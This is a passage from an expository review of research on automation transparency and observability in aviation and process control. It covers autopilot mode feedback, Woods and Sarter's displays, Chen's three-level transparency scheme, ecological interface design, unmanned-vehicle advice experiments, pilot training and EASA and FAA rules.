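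Making information available to a crew does not ensure that they notice it. The crews of the 747 and the leaking aircraft could have seen the control wheel turning, since autopilots move the same controls that pilots use. When Norman took part in an informal simulator re-enactment of the leak, the second officer also missed the wheel's movement, although he had read the report of the original incident.

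Norman thought designers neglect feedback because the automation works without it. A programmer could easily add a message about a turning wheel, but the next failure would be different. To report unexpected trouble of any kind, a system would have to work out what its settings imply, for example that the level in an unused tank should stay constant. Norman wrote that nobody knew how to build such a system. He concluded that automation was not powerful enough, since it could take over routine work but could not handle every abnormal event or keep people informed.

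In a later essay on self-driving cars, Norman argued that automation is most dangerous when it does nearly everything, because the people supervising it grow complacent. Someone who has watched a car drive itself safely for a thousand hours may not be looking when it displays a useful warning.

### Observable and directable automation

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, say that designers should make automation observable and directable from the start. Automation is observable if its users can see what it is doing and what it will do next, and directable if they can easily redirect it when they see a need to intervene.

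A display can contain all the necessary data and still be hard to use. Woods and Sarter define observability by the mental work a person has to do to get meaning from the data. By their test, a display should help people notice things they were not looking for. The small mode labels in airliners fail this test because a pilot has to stare at them to catch a change. Woods and Sarter want displays that draw attention to changes, show what should happen next and when, and form patterns that a pilot can check at a glance.

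To help operators anticipate automation, Woods and Sarter recommend feedback that increases in stages. On the 747, a mark on the display might have grown as the autopilot used up half and then three-quarters of its available correction. A sound with every small adjustment would annoy the crew, while an alarm at the limit of the autopilot's control would come too late. Adding an alarm for each new problem would not help either, as the operators at Three Mile Island discovered. Woods and Sarter admit that designers would have to find the right stages by testing prototypes with crews.

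A user who can see a problem but cannot redirect the machine has to take over completely. Woods and Sarter criticise designs that offer only this option, because the person loses the machine's help when things are already going wrong. A better design would let a pilot change one part of a plan, such as the route around a storm, and leave the automation to fly the rest.

### A descent that does not begin

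Suppose an airliner is cruising at 35,000 feet and its flight management computer has calculated where the descent should start. The autopilot will not descend below the altitude set on the panel, which prevents it from starting down before air traffic control gives permission. The controller has cleared the crew to descend, but they have forgotten to change the panel setting from 35,000 feet. When the aircraft reaches the calculated point, it stays at 35,000 feet.

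An aircraft flying at 450 knots covers 7.5 nautical miles a minute. A normal three-degree descent path drops about 320 feet per nautical mile, or 2,400 feet a minute at that speed. If the aircraft stays level past its descent point, two minutes later it is 4,800 feet too high, and the crew must descend more steeply or fly extra miles. The mode label and the altitude reading have been correct throughout, but neither has changed, so neither attracts the pilots' attention.

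Woods and Sarter proposed a vertical profile display, which shows the flight from the side as a moving map shows it from above. On such a display, the pilots could see the planned path bend downwards and the predicted path continue straight ahead before the aircraft reached the descent point. Woods and Sarter warn that this display is harder to design than a map because it has to relate height to position and time. Boeing and Airbus have since put side views of the flight path on some of their airliners.

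Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, offer a general scheme for choosing what to show. They worked on military robots and planning software, and based their scheme on a theory in which people perceive a situation, understand it and then project how it will develop. Their three levels apply to the descent as follows:

| Level | What the operator sees | In the descent, 15 miles before it should start |
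|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goal and intended action | Holding 35,000 feet, with 35,000 set as the target |
| 2 | Reasons and constraints | The planned path goes down, but the altitude on the panel does not allow a descent |
| 3 | Projected outcome and its uncertainty | The aircraft will stay level and be 4,800 feet too high in four minutes |

Chen and colleagues think an operator does not always need all three levels. When time is short, the intended action and the projected outcome may be enough. A pilot who knows the rule about the panel can reset the altitude after seeing only the flat line. The reasons at level 2, which resemble an answer to MYCIN's WHY command, are more useful to a pilot who has forgotten the rule or never learned it.

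A projection can also look precise but be wrong, for example if the computer has the wrong wind or runway. Pilots who have come to rely on the display may be slow to doubt it.

### Showing the constraints of a plant

Chen and colleagues' scheme describes what a machine is doing. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, instead proposed that displays in power stations and chemical plants show the process itself in a way that makes faults visible. They were concerned with events that neither operators nor designers had anticipated. Designers cannot write a procedure for such an event or choose displays by listing the information needed to diagnose it.

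Their solution starts from the constraints that hold while a plant works properly. Some are laws of nature, and others follow from the plant's purpose and equipment. A fault breaks at least one of them, so displaying the constraints can reveal a fault that nobody anticipated.

The leaking tank's automatic controller keeps the level normal by opening the inlet valve further. If 10.5 litres a second flow in, 10 litres a second flow out through the proper pipe, and the level stays the same, half a litre a second is leaking. An ordinary display shows the three numbers separately, and each looks normal. An ecological display might draw the inflow and outflow as two bars joined by a line whose slope should match the change in level. The line would slope while the level stayed steady, and the operator would see the mismatch without an alarm designed for leaks.

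Vicente and Rasmussen decide what to display by describing a plant at five levels: its purpose, the flows of mass and energy, general functions such as cooling, the capacities of the components, and their location and appearance. In the example, an operator would notice the leak at the level of mass and energy flows, then move down to find the faulty pipe or up to judge whether the plant can still serve its purpose.

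Vicente and Rasmussen reported only preliminary experimental support for their theory. In 2008 Catherine Burns and colleagues tested ecological displays with licensed nuclear plant operators in a simulator. The displays improved the operators' awareness of the plant mainly in situations the designers had not planned for, which is where the theory predicts a benefit. However, being aware of a fault is only part of dealing with it.

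### Tests of transparency

The best-known test of the three-level scheme is Mercado and colleagues' *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). Students commanded a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered a second-best alternative. The students completed eight missions with each of three displays. One showed only the basic plan, another added the agent's reasons, and the third also showed what the agent was uncertain about.

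In three of every eight missions, the recommended plan was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions or an intelligence report. Students who accepted every recommendation would therefore have chosen correctly only 62.5 per cent of the time.

Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, reports that adding reasons increased how often the students followed good recommendations by 11 per cent, to 87 per cent, and that adding uncertainty brought this to 89 per cent. The students also dealt better with wrong recommendations. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reports that they were best at accepting correct plans and rejecting incorrect ones when they had the fullest display, with no increase in workload or response times.

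Most experiments on explained advice found no such improvement in rejecting errors. Mercado's students had received messages that helped them judge the plan, and the display let them compare these with the agent's reasons. For example, a student who knew the commander wanted a wide search could see that the agent had favoured a fast vehicle with poor coverage.

Other experiments found drawbacks. Stowers and colleagues repeated the study with a slightly different display, and the fullest version again produced the best performance, but the students took longer to decide. Helldin and colleagues showed people how accurate and certain a target-classifying system was. The participants' classifications improved, but they worked more slowly and had a higher workload.

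Extra detail can also cancel the benefit. Wright and colleagues had people guide a convoy with help from an agent called RoboLeader, which sometimes recommended changing route. When RoboLeader gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead, people accepted its suggestions less complacently and chose better routes. When it also showed how old that information was, performance fell back to about where it was with no reason given. An hour-old report may be outdated or still accurate, and participants had no obvious way to tell which. In a second experiment, where participants had information about both routes from the start, adding reasons helped little overall.

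Selkowitz and colleagues studied a task closer to supervising a running process. Participants watched for threats while keeping track of a robot that carried supplies and chose its own actions. They understood the robot's reasons and predicted its next state better when the display included projected outcomes. Adding information about uncertainty did not help further, and workload did not differ between displays. The improvement in understanding was modest, with the choice of display accounting for about 6 per cent of the variation in scores.

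Later experiments with unmanned vehicles gave mixed results. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, greater transparency made people's use of the advice more accurate and improved decision times and perceived workload. Telling some participants to slow down and check the display when their trust was inappropriate did not improve their accuracy. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) found no gain in accuracy from transparency, but people checked the automation less, which the paper counts as a benefit. Less checking would be a benefit if the display had already shown people what they needed to know, but it could also lead to misuse when the display is misleading.

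*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice. More transparent displays improved accuracy but did not make up for the harm from the shorter limit. The JetBlue upset lasted less than half as long as that limit.

Reviews of the research also disagree. Several, including Sargent, Walters and Wickens's *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (2023), associate transparency with more accurate use of automation, without longer decision times or higher perceived workload. Rajabiyazdi, who wrote a University of Toronto thesis on transparency, combined ten studies of task performance and could not conclude that transparency improves it on average. Ten studies with different tasks and displays may be too few to detect an effect. The disagreement makes it unsafe to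 assume that a new display will help just because it shows more information.

Operators' acceptance of automated advice does not show that it improves their performance. In 2016 Carl Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn published an experiment in which 16 professional air traffic controllers received what they thought were a computer's solutions to conflicts between aircraft. Some were disguised copies of the controller's own earlier solutions, and others came from a colleague. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often and responded to them faster. They were recognising a familiar way of working, which gave them a reason to accept the advice whether or not it was safer.

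### Teaching pilots the autopilot's logic

A display helps pilots only if they know what its readings imply. In *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, Mauro distinguishes inadequate mental models from inadequate information about the automation's current state, and argues that they need different remedies. In the descent example, a pilot may know that the panel setting limits the descent but fail to notice the setting, or may read it correctly without knowing that it limits the descent. A better display is the obvious remedy for the first problem, and training for the second.

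Mauro and colleagues suggest teaching four things about every mode: what it controls, what data it uses, what targets it pursues, and what it does when it reaches or fails to reach a target. A pilot who had learned the descent mode this way would know that it follows a calculated path but stops at the altitude set on the panel. Mauro and colleagues did not test such a course, but they found that pilots' ability to explain surprises was unrelated to where they had learned about automation, so none of the usual kinds of training seems to have solved the problem.

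*Autopilot Tutor* describes a training program that Sherry, Feary and colleagues built from the logic of a real autopilot's software. They had found that the same mode labels could appear whether the aircraft was going to level off at its assigned altitude or fly away from it. The tutor gives the pilot an instruction from air traffic control, such as to climb to 6,000 feet, and the pilot carries it out on a simulated panel. The tutor corrects mistakes immediately. Extra labels show what each control will do in the current situation, and the tutor gradually removes them as the pilot improves.

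Sherry and colleagues had only planned a test of the tutor, but some of them had already tested a related idea. In 1998 Michael Feary and colleagues had three groups of airline pilots fly a complete trip in a simulator. One group was first trained in the logic of the automation's vertical guidance. Another had the same training and also flew with new mode labels, which described the aircraft's behaviour, such as climbing or descending, instead of its control modes. Training improved performance, and adding the new labels improved it further. No group had the labels without the training, so the study did not test the labels alone.

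Airlines may not give pilots enough time to learn all this. Woods and Sarter found that economic pressure leads airlines to use better teaching methods to shorten courses rather than to teach more in the same time. They recommend that pilots keep practising unusual situations throughout their careers, partly on cheap simulators that reproduce only some of the cockpit.

### What aviation regulators require

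European and American rules for airliners already require much of what Norman and Woods wanted, though they don't use the word "explanation". Equipment must behave in ways that are predictable and unambiguous to the crew, and must let them intervene in a way suited to the task. Autopilots must indicate their current mode, any mode that is waiting to engage, and any change or reversion between modes. The Airbus that crashed at Strasbourg and the Boeing that crashed at San Francisco both showed their active modes, so how much such a rule helps depends on how noticeable it requires the indication to be.

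Systems based on machine learning are harder to fit into these rules, because nobody writes their logic by hand. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines explainability as giving people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an AI system produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. Its 2024 guidance distinguishes explanations for engineers and investigators from explanations for the people who use the system in operation. After the JetBlue upset, for example, only engineers and investigators could use an explanation. Developers have to decide which outputs to explain to users, and consider the urgency of the situation when deciding when to explain them. In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed regulatory framework for trustworthy AI in aviation, which builds on this guidance.

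The US Federal Aviation Administration has been less specific. Its 2024 roadmap is a plan for working out how to approve AI systems, and does not set detailed requirements for explaining their outputs to pilots. In it, the agency distinguishes AI that finishes training before it enters service from AI that keeps learning in use. The agency also warns against treating AI as a person, since responsibility has to remain with people.

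### Supervising a process and judging advice

Transparency is likely to work better for supervision than explanations do for advice. A pilot can compare a predicted path with the clearance from air traffic control and, within minutes, with what the aircraft does. Someone who reads an explanation of why a student will probably graduate has nothing similar to compare it with and may wait years for the outcome. A projected path can also alert a pilot who, like the Asiana crew, has no reason to ask a question.

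Part of the apparent difference comes from how researchers measure success. Selkowitz and colleagues asked whether people understood the robot and could predict what it would do. Explanations of advice also improve understanding in some experiments, but look disappointing when researchers count the mistakes people catch. Studies of transparency that measured the accuracy of decisions also had mixed results.

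Many of the transparency experiments also tested advice. The students in Mercado's experiment accepted or rejected a recommended plan, much as people in other experiments accepted or rejected a verdict on the price of a used car. They could identify bad plans because they could check the agent's reasons against relevant information from another source. Mazes and cited sources helped people catch errors in advice in a similar way. Being able to check the machine against something else may therefore matter more than whether it is flying an aircraft or recommending a plan.

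Errors were also far more common in the experiments than in a cockpit. Mercado's agent was wrong in three of eight missions, whereas automation seldom surprises airline pilots. Pilots are more likely to keep checking a display if they can see at a glance whether the predicted path has diverged from the planned one.
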